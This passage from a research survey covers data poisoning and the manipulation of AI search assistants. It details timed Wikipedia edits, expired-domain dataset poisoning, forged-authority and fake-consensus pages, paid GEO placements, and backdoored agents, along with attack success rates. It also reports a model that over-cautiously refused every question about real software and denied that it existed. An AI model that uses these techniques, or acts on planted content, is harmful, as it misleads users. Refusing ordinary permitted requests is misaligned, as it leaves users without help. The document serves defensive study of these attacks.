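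Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten web-scale datasets. By buying expired domains for at most 60 dollars a year, somebody could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M. Even on the day of its release, COYO-700M had 0.1 percent of its images on cheap expired domains, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

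To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60 percent of trials. In a second test, the replacements made a safety filter label a chosen image as unsafe in more than 90 percent of trials. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

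Wikipedia is a different case, because outsiders can edit its pages but editors undo most vandalism quickly. Training sets, however, use periodic snapshots, which keep whatever a page contained when it was copied. The snapshot schedule was predictable, so a manipulator could have edited a page shortly before it was copied, and the edit would have stayed in the snapshot even after editors removed it from Wikipedia.

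Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles. They used records of past edits and snapshots and changed nothing on the site. The estimate leaves out limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on abusive accounts, so the real share would be much lower. But a manipulator who needs 250 documents needs only a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia's millions of articles. For the other languages studied, estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets, and training sets for those languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more.

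The researchers proposed a remedy for each problem:

- **Content hashes.** A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the dataset lists a hash for each image, the downloading program can discard images that no longer match.
- **Delayed or shuffled snapshots.** Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections by trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also make the moment of copying hard to predict.

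Rejecting images whose hashes have changed discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that still matches.

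By the 2024 revision of the paper, six of the datasets had published hashes of their images, and the most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of requests, could check them. Three newer datasets came out without hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but the paper reports no change to the procedure.

### Why a trained model is harder to correct

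A search engine can demote a page, but a trained model doesn't store each document as a separate entry that its developer could delete. Training on a document changes many parameters slightly, and later documents change the same parameters again. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned documents, which takes as much computation as the first training run.

The developer also has to know that something is wrong. Searchers can see spam in the results and report it, but a backdoor has no visible effect until somebody uses the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on one standard set of clean tasks.

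Further training on clean data takes less compute but is unreliable. After Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch languages, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data, but three cases were too few to explain the pattern. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded after fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor did not. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't tell which outcome to expect.

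Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. This works whatever the trigger is, because the agent still has to issue the command. It wouldn't help with a false statement about berries, which does harm when somebody believes it.

Copies make correction even slower. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which presents a small language model, combines Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, all of which derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates cut the combined data by 11.6 percent, and most of the overlap was between these Common Crawl collections. A poisoned page may therefore sit in several datasets with different maintainers, and deleting it from one doesn't remove it from the others or from copies that people have already downloaded. The fifth assumption, that errors can be corrected once they are found, holds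 for the next model if its developer removes the page from every source, but not for models already in use.

### Which checks address which route

Because correction is so slow, checks before training matter more than they do in search. Each works against particular routes:

| Route into the data | Check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The contents change after somebody lists the address | Content hashes | Pages that were already false when the maintainer computed the hash |
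| A short-lived edit just before a snapshot | Delayed or shuffled snapshots | Subtle edits, and pages that few editors watch |
| Many copies of one text | Deduplication | Reworded copies, and comments inside different articles |
| A comment on an honest page | Separate treatment of comments | Falsehoods in the article itself |
| New pages on a host that the manipulator owns or can write on | Provenance records | False pages from hosts with a good record |

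Deduplication now goes beyond identical files. *MobileLLM-R2* first used hashes to remove exact copies, then converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removed texts whose numbers were very similar. This removes the extra copies when someone posts one page 250 times, and it can catch light rewording. But a manipulator can still use a language model to write 250 articles that differ in subject and style. In Graf and colleagues' tests, removing duplicate documents made no difference to whether planted comments survived, because each comment was part of a different page.

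A provenance record shows where a document came from, when the crawler copied it and, ideally, who could write on the page. With it, a builder can treat a newspaper's article differently from the comments beneath it. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account, and comparing crawls to flag pages with new comments. Giving those pages less weight would also reduce the weight of the honest articles and discussions on them. A builder who finds one poisoned page can also use provenance records to look for others from the same host or the same week before training the next model.

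Large web crawls have no trusted original to check a page against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that builders could accept a claim only if it appears on many different websites. But one manipulator can run many sites cheaply, so this rule would help only if builders could tell which sites were independent. It would also exclude a correct warning about a rare shrub if only one botanical garden had published it.

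## What assistants inherit from search ranking and what they add

An assistant that searches the web benefits from the search engine's corrections and spam defences, unlike a model that relies only on its training. But it adds a language model that combines a few pages into a single answer, and manipulators can target that step too.

### From question to answer

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that they work in three broad stages. Suppose someone asks whether a child can safely eat the berries on a garden shrub.

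- **Understanding.** The assistant decides whether it needs to search at all. If it does, it usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries, as eight of the ten products clearly did.
- **Retrieval.** It sends the queries to a search engine or to its own index, collects the results and may re-rank them by its own criteria.
- **Summarizing.** The language model reads the remaining pages and writes an answer, with links to some of them. The text it has in front of it at this point is called its context.

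Authority matters mostly during retrieval. On popular queries, most of the assistants tested favoured highly ranked domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50 percent higher than Google's. Favouring these domains makes results more reliable, but it also makes a hacked page or a planted comment on a reputable site more useful to manipulators.

### How old spam fares

To test the assistants against traditional spam, the researchers needed sites that had already fooled a search engine. They ran 11,800 queries on Google, saved the first 50 results for each, and used detection software to find manipulative sites. From these they built a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a query and a site that ranked for it. It has 200 pairs for each of five methods:

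- link farms
- keyword stuffing, which packs a page with popular search terms
- redirects, including ones from hacked reputable sites
- cloaking, which shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors see
- semantic confusion, which hides illicit advertising in copied legitimate text

They put each query to nine of the assistants three times and checked whether the site appeared among the links in the answer. (They left out the tenth, Google's AI Overviews, because it was not reliably available.)

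| Stage | Share of incoming attacks stopped | Attacks left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 15.7% | 843 |
| Retrieval | 98.2% | 15 |
| Summarizing | 85.2% | 2 |

Overall, the assistants stopped 99.78 percent of the attacks. Later work also quotes 98.2 percent from this study, but that is the share stopped at retrieval, among attacks that reached it. The two figures are consistent, because multiplying the fractions of attacks that get through each of the three stages (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) gives about 0.0022, or 0.22 percent.

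Link farms succeeded even less often than the average attack, with 99.96 percent stopped. Semantic confusion succeeded most often, and on Komo, a small commercial assistant, about 4.5 percent of semantic confusion attacks ended up in the answer.

This is the clearest case of an old defence carrying over to AI, but the figure somewhat overstates how well the assistants resist spam. A site counted as successful on Google if it appeared anywhere in the first 50 results, even where few searchers would have seen it. Each site was also included in the benchmark because it ranked for one particular query, and the assistants often searched with slightly different wording. When the researchers entered rewritten queries into Google, 98.16 percent of them no longer brought up the site. Much of the protection may therefore come from the change of wording, and other spam could rank for the new wording.

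ChatGPT let none of the attacks through, partly because it did not search for 75.8 percent of the queries. In about two-thirds of those cases it wrongly treated the search terms as a statement, and it refused for safety reasons only in the rest.

Another measurement avoids the wording problem by counting every illicit site, not just the one in the benchmark. For queries about illegal goods and services, between 0.7 and 11 percent of the references that seven assistants retrieved were illicit. In the final answers, the share was at most 3.5 percent. The language models thus removed much of the retrieved spam, even though most were small models from 2024.

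### Tactics aimed at the language model

Chen, Hong and colleagues also tried seven tactics designed for assistants. They set up 450 test sites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. They used each tactic on 50 sites and, for comparison, left 50 sites plain and used semantic confusion on another 50. The researchers then asked the assistants for product recommendations and restricted the search to their own domain, so the sites competed only with each other. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the sites, which left seven assistants.

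The two strongest tactics were dividing the text into shorter passages and anticipating how an assistant would rewrite the question. Sites using each tactic made up at least twice as large a share of the test sites retrieved as plain sites did on most of the seven assistants. On Perplexity, for example, the share was 28 percent for sites with short passages and 7 percent for plain sites.

Linking 50 sites to each other in a small link farm helped on only three of the seven assistants, compared with leaving the sites unlinked. Semantic confusion, the most successful of the old methods, had almost no effect.

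These percentages show which pages an assistant prefers when it can choose only among test sites. They are not success rates on the open web, where a page would first have to get past a retrieval stage that stopped 98 percent of the older attacks.

### Once a page is in the context

People seldom open low-ranked search results, which limits the influence of those pages, but a language model can read the tenth result as easily as the first. A page with little authority can therefore shape the answer once the assistant has fetched it, and the user may never learn that the other nine pages contradicted it.

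How often this happens depends mainly on the model. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a framework called SearchGEO. The researchers asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each question, they took ten real Google results and replaced one or three of them with invented pages promoting a product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that product or service. Each model faced 264 attacks, and the success rate ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

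The table shows seven of the models and the three most effective kinds of attack.

| Model | All attacks | One source with forged authority | Three sources that seem to agree independently | A forged authority and two sources that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
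| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 models | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Misleading search snippets and text hidden from human readers hardly ever worked. The effective attacks imitated the evidence that authority weighting depends on, such as an institutional name, agreement between sources, or citations.

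In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose with the number of apparently independent sources, from 39 percent with one to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same source did not raise it. This is the same problem as fake identities, because one person can write all three pages. A model that treats their agreement as independent confirmation makes the same mistake as a ranking formula that counts links from a link farm.

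The most resistant models avoided the planted claims in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most of the three, yet the attacks succeeded more often against it than against the other two, so extra searching is not enough. Cheaper models also did worse than more expensive ones from the same developer, and users may not know they are getting less protection. Adding a warning about unreliable sources to the model's instructions helped all three models the researchers tried it on, but Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the planted product in 24.6 percent of cases.

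A score of zero can also reflect too much caution. In a separate test, the researchers asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions and in eight cases denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons existed. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but when the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, the model recommended installing that add-on every time.

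Attacks can also influence an answer without winning a recommendation. When attacks that combined authority and citations failed to win one, they still moved the answer noticeably towards the manipulator's aim in 15 percent of cases. A language model judged this, so the exact share is uncertain, but counting only recommendations would miss the effect.

SearchGEO takes for granted that the planted pages appear in the search results. A manipulator on the open web has to achieve that first:

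$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{endorsed if retrieved})$$

If planted pages were retrieved 2 percent of the time, roughly the rate older attacks achieved, even Gemini 3 Flash would endorse the product in only about 0.6 percent of cases. Assistants therefore still depend heavily on the quality of search. When no other page matches the question, however, a planted page is almost certain to be retrieved.

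### When optimisation fails

A growing industry offers generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or repeat it. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested legitimate GEO methods, such as making a text more fluent, more authoritative in tone or richer in statistics. For each of more than 1,900 queries, they gave a language model the documents found, rewrote one of them, and checked whether the model then cited it earlier.

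Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all of them for product recommendations. No method helped when the model answered questions, and no method worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 2024 paper that introduced GEO reported more promising results, but Puerto and colleagues point out that it mainly counted how many words an answer devoted to a page, which is a poor measure of whether the model prefers that page.

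A document's position in the context mattered far more than its wording. The best rewriting method moved a shop's product up by an average of 0.36 places in the model's list, whereas putting the product's description first in the context moved it up by 2.77. Conventional search ranking therefore still matters if higher-ranked results also appear earlier in the context.

SearchGEO found no significant effect of position, but it measured whether the model recommended a product at all, using three planted pages that all supported that product. In C-SEO Bench, similar products competed for places in a list, where a small advantage can decide the order. SearchGEO also tested position on only one model and 44 questions, so it could have missed a modest effect.

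The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competing pages were rewritten the same way, since one page can move up only if another moves down. Honest rewriting therefore does little to promote a page, but assistants may still be vulnerable to invented evidence, which C-SEO Bench did not test.

Both experiments gave the model fixed or stored search results. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published their test pages on a public website and asked real assistants to read them. They invented 80 brands and created six versions of a product for each, all with identical specifications. They left the text of one version unchanged and rewrote each of the other five with a different GEO method. ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok then ranked the six versions.

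One method, CORE, got its version placed first for 76 percent of the brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. None of the other four methods exceeded 12 percent on any of the three. One of them added statistics, and all 80 of its descriptions contained numbers that the specifications did not support, but it still did worse than chance.

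CORE succeeded under favourable conditions. It revises a text in response to a model's rankings, and the researchers had used ChatGPT's own rankings of these products in the last round of revisions. When they gave the same texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5 without web access, CORE's version usually came last and the original text did best. The assistants also agreed on the best version for only about half to two-thirds of the brands.

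The results for Gemini were unstable too. With equal prices, CORE came first for 82.5 percent of brands when the pages were in random order, but for only 24 and 29 percent in two fixed orders, one of which put CORE at the top of the list. Order alone can hardly explain the gap, so something else probably changed between the runs.

Kong and colleagues supplied the pages' addresses, so the pages were live but did not have to rank in a search. All six versions were on the same site, so authority could not distinguish them either. Part of the benefit of GEO therefore remains on live assistants when a user has to choose between nearly identical products. No experiment here shows that rewriting alone can get an obscure page into an assistant's context when better-known pages cover the same subject.

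### Questions on which nobody reliable has written

Researchers call a subject with little or no trustworthy coverage a data void. A page with almost no authority can rank first for a rare search term, such as a shrub name that appears only on the manipulator's page. An assistant can hide this weakness by answering confidently from the only page it found.

The Pravda network is the best-known case. It consists of about 150 websites based in Moscow and, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site.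 The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, had already suggested that the network was targeting chatbots, a tactic now known as "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33 percent of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, using 13 questions. Of the 416 answers collected, only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site.

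The subjects of the questions do not explain the difference. Five came from NewsGuard's report and another five were about equally obscure claims, so most of the test should have favoured the network. Alyukov and colleagues blame NewsGuard's methods, saying it did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones meant to get around safety filters, and counted false claims even when a chatbot had identified them as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested more products, some of which may have been weaker.

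Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites, 14 responded to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the other obscure questions. None came from questions about claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that thin coverage was a more likely cause than successful grooming.

The evidence for thin coverage is good, but it does not rule out manipulation. An invented story is thinly covered until someone reports on it, so a network trying to influence assistants would also have the most success with obscure questions. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. Their results do count against the broader fear that millions of articles had changed what chatbots said about well-covered subjects.

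The links also suggest that the network's content reached these answers through search. A test of finished products with web access can hardly show whether the network had affected the models' training. Some developers have taken precautions against that risk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual language model, describes how its builders excluded the network's domains from the training data.

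### More recent evidence

Later studies have found larger effects than Alyukov and colleagues did. In July 2026 the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or reinforced the claims and 52 percent rebutted them.

The sources that assistants cite also vary with the language of the question. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. An answer can cite a source without presenting its claims as true. The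 share of answers citing these sources did not rise before the election, so the researchers attributed the difference mainly to how assistants retrieve pages.

There is plenty of news in Russian, but *TildeOpen LLM* argues that on politically sensitive subjects, much of it reflects the state's view because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. An authority score would probably not correct this, because large state outlets attract many links. An assistant that searches only in Russian may also never compare these outlets with sources in other languages.

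Other governments have reportedly tried to supply chatbots with material. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days, apparently to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. An advertising firm working for the Israeli government created the think tank's site. The article gives no measurement of whether any chatbot changed its answers, so the case is evidence only of an attempt.

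The strongest results come from questions chosen because few sources cover them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else. Each model repeated the claim in about 70 percent of its 128 answers. Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 percent. Across all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 percent and Mistral in about 34 percent.

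These percentages describe the questions GDI selected, not ordinary use, but they still show how much the answer depends on the model when retrieval finds no better sources. GDI also removed 191 known sites from Claude's search results, but the test was too small to show whether this changed how often Claude agreed with the claims.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Across eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated as fact that Russia controlled the village, and at least once said there was no evidence for this. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found only Russian state media reports of it and no independent confirmation.

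A search engine's ranking can't show that none of the pages is reliable, because it only orders the available pages, and one of them comes first even if all of them are poor. An assistant can say that it has found no reliable source, but to do so it has to judge whether the best page is good enough on its own, which is harder than deciding whether it is better than the others.

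## Posting on sources that assistants already trust

If an assistant never retrieves a manipulator's own website, the manipulator can post on a site that the assistant already cites. Many such sites carry user-generated content, so the manipulator may need only an account and a few minutes, rather than having to hack a server or rent a section of a newspaper's website. This route exploits the third assumption, that a host's standing is evidence about each page on it.

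### Where the citations go

In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions about products, technical facts, news and opinions to ten assistants: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

A few domains received a large share of the citations. The 20 most cited domains accounted for 20.5 percent of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8 percent of those of Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, and the other assistants fell in between. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform that Baidu runs. ChatGPT's most cited domain, Wikipedia, received only 3.2 percent of its citations. The assistants also favoured different sites, so a manipulator can't reach all of them through one site.

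How often an assistant cites a host depends partly on who owns the host, so frequent citation does not necessarily mean a high authority score. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, gave 25.9 percent of its citations to domains that ByteDance owns or is closely tied to, 13.5 times the share that the same domains received from the other assistants. Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, favoured Baidu's domains to about the same degree. Links from other sites are unlikely to explain these preferences, since every assistant could count the same links.

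Of the ten domains each assistant cites most, between six and ten let ordinary users publish. Some of the cited pages may still come from broadcasters and companies, which also publish on domains such as YouTube. To find out how hard it is to post, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder platforms because it expects new members to earn points from other members' votes and its moderators delete a lot.

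### An unknown writer on two kinds of host

Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles on nine platforms that the assistants often cited. Each platform got one article on each of three subjects: an engineering concept the researchers had invented, a keyboard they had also invented, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. The articles contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise if an assistant repeated them. They asked all ten assistants about the three subjects every day for a week.

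| Subject | Assistants that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a made-up detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only assistants that cited an article on the subject at least once, starting from the day each first did so. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5 percent of the 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5 percent repeated a made-up detail. The invented concept was the easiest possible case because no other page on the web mentioned it. The articles on the programming question competed with a lot of existing discussion and did much worse, although the subjects also differ in other ways.

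To compare hosts, the researchers wrote five pairs of matched articles about little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a platform that the assistants often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first. The researchers then added articles to the rarely cited sites to see how many it would take to catch up. The most successful of these sites needed 20. A self-hosted WordPress site with 40 articles received no citations within a week.

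Authority weighting worked as intended on the WordPress site. Nobody had vouched for the site, and adding pages did not make up for that, just as a bigger link farm gains nothing under TrustRank. But the writer was equally unknown on the platforms where one article was enough. Under the earlier formula, a new page without links gets its host's score, so a claim that poisonous berries are edible might score 0.8 on a gardening forum and 0.01 on a brand-new website. Both host scores may be accurate, but neither contains information about the writer.

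The comparison is small, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it as a general measure of how much a post on one host is worth relative to a post on another. Destinations, hosts and indexing delays varied together. A search engine may not have crawled the WordPress site within a week. That would also be authority weighting in a sense, because crawlers use links to find sites and decide which to visit first.

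Deleting the articles took effect more slowly than posting them. The researchers deleted all 27 after 11 days and kept asking questions for another four. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept throughout those four days, and several other assistants occasionally cited deleted articles. An assistant that searches the web can keep using a deleted page until its index or stored copies are updated.

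### Ten more inventions and one purchase

The first invented concept could have been a lucky choice, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more, including a television show, a theme park and a soymilk shop. They posted about each one once on each of three platforms and collected 210 answers about it over a week. Nine of the ten were picked up by at least one assistant. Overall, 32.4 percent of the answers cited a post and 28.8 percent repeated a made-up detail.

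Results varied widely between inventions. Eight assistants cited the posts about a photography project, which appeared in 58.1 percent of answers. Only three cited those about a smart-home device, which appeared in 22.4 percent. A scented storage box never appeared, apparently because the assistants misread or rewrote its name. Rewritten queries gave similar protection against older spam in the benchmark by Chen, Hong and colleagues. DeepSeek cited none of the ten inventions. Posts about nine of the ten succeeded with other assistants, but nobody else had written about these subjects, so the result would be a poor forecast for a product in a crowded category, such as a new brand of running shoe.

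Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues found 13 GEO providers. Advertised prices in the English-language market ranged from 29 to 2,500 dollars a month. The researchers bought a Chinese vendor's cheapest option for 14 dollars and asked it to promote an invented research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had delivered 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had earlier posted for unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details that no assistant had mentioned before the purchase.

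The researchers present this as a single case with one vendor, one subject and one assistant. It shows that the service exists and can work, but not how often it succeeds. A few sales would cover the 14-dollar cost if the service also worked for products with real competitors, but the purchase did not test that.

### The same pages for many questions

One comment on a forum can affect many answers if an assistant keeps returning to the same forum page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) measured how often this happens with deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. Running many searches should turn up varied sources, and a manipulator can't know in advance what the agent will search for.

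The researchers ran 176 questions through three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and the commercial agents of OpenAI and Google. The questions fell into 11 groups, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, choosing antivirus software or finding a good brunch. Pages from eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23 percent of what the open agents retrieved.

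In at least ten of the 11 groups, each open agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions that compared products. For the commercial agents, the researchers could see only the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's agent, which cited one video about cancelling a Comcast service 19 times. OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages in 748 citations. Almost no user-generated pages recurred across questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because sites such as those of health authorities dominated the results. Good coverage by reliable sources therefore leaves a manipulator with fewer pages to use.

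Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of altering one page by simulating the change, without posting anything. For each open agent and group of questions, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs. Whenever the search engine returned that page, their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the page's short excerpt before passing it to the agent.

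| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the altered page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited it, out of all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invention, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named the invention, out of runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38 to 51 percent of reports cited the planted text. Those figures match the last row, which covers only the runs that retrieved the page and counts the reports that named the invention. Across all runs, 22 to 37 percent of reports named it. Altering three pages instead of one raised this share to between 33 and 46 percent, mainly because the agents were more likely to retrieve at least one altered page.

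The test favoured the manipulator in some ways. The researchers picked their pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. They also made sure the planted words were in the excerpt, whereas a real search engine chooses its own excerpt and a moderator might delete the comment first. In a harder version, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the very end, where the agents were least likely to notice them. The planted text was at most 3.9 percent of everything retrieved, but between 18 and 31 percent of all reports still named the invention.

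GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote these reports. Models differed greatly in the SearchGEO tests, so newer and stronger ones might name the inventions less often. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described the result as applying to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Zhang and colleagues did not attack either, because that would have required publishing false recommendations on the real web. The finding about recurring pages probably depends less on the model, and the citations of Google's agent support it.

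The manipulation's success also depended on the subject. When the agents retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45 to 100 percent of their reports, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 percent. In a further test, the researchers asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements and similar substances that lack good evidence. These questions were more varied, so the agent received planted text in only 21.5 percent of runs, and it recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of runs.

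### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to drop user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight platforms for Co-STORM, so no altered page on them could reach a report. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An automated quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but the loss they measured is tiny. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and doesn't capture what readers lose when first-hand accounts disappear. That is plausible for somebody trying to cancel a contract, who may learn more from people who have done it than from the company's help page. Still, OpenAI's agent hardly cited pages with such accounts, so a commercial product can apparently do without them, at least as visible sources.

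Blocking the eight platforms would also miss many smaller forums where anybody can write, and it would remove Wikipedia, which many people would want to keep. A complete list would remove much more than a sixth of some assistants' sources. Among the products that Liu and colleagues tested, at least six of the ten most cited domains accepted posts from the public, and a complete list for Wenxin would have to include its owner's platform.

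Other defences try to recognise the planted text:

- **Asking a language model to check each excerpt.** Checking only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of times an agent calls its model, and checking every page would add 33 to 61 percent. The researchers worked out these costs but gave no detection rate.
- **Filtering out unnatural text.** Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used garbled strings of words, which software can spot because they are hard to predict. The planted recommendations were more predictable than genuine posts. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a filter that discards unpredictable text would throw out real people's posts first.
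- **Looking for odd reports.** A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on related questions resembled each other. An attack changes only a sentence or two, so the rest of the report looks normal.

The comparison of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clean reports answered different questions and would have differed anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. But a real user has no clean version of their report to compare with.

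### A network with almost no readers

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, mapped a commercial operation. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients, and kept those that seemed coordinated, for example because they shared titles or posted about a client within a day of each other. This led them to 3,755 accounts on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts, which had published an estimated 466,357 paid placements.

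Only the two ordered articles are certain to be paid placements, and the others are inferred to be. An identified client is named in the title of 11 percent of the placements, and software classified the rest by their wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the label on 89 percent of them. The membership rule included nearly all the accounts that a reviewer judged to belong to the network, but it also included five of the seven ordinary accounts in the sample. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, but the total probably contains some ordinary accounts. The search also probably missed about a third of the accounts it could have reached on Bilibili.

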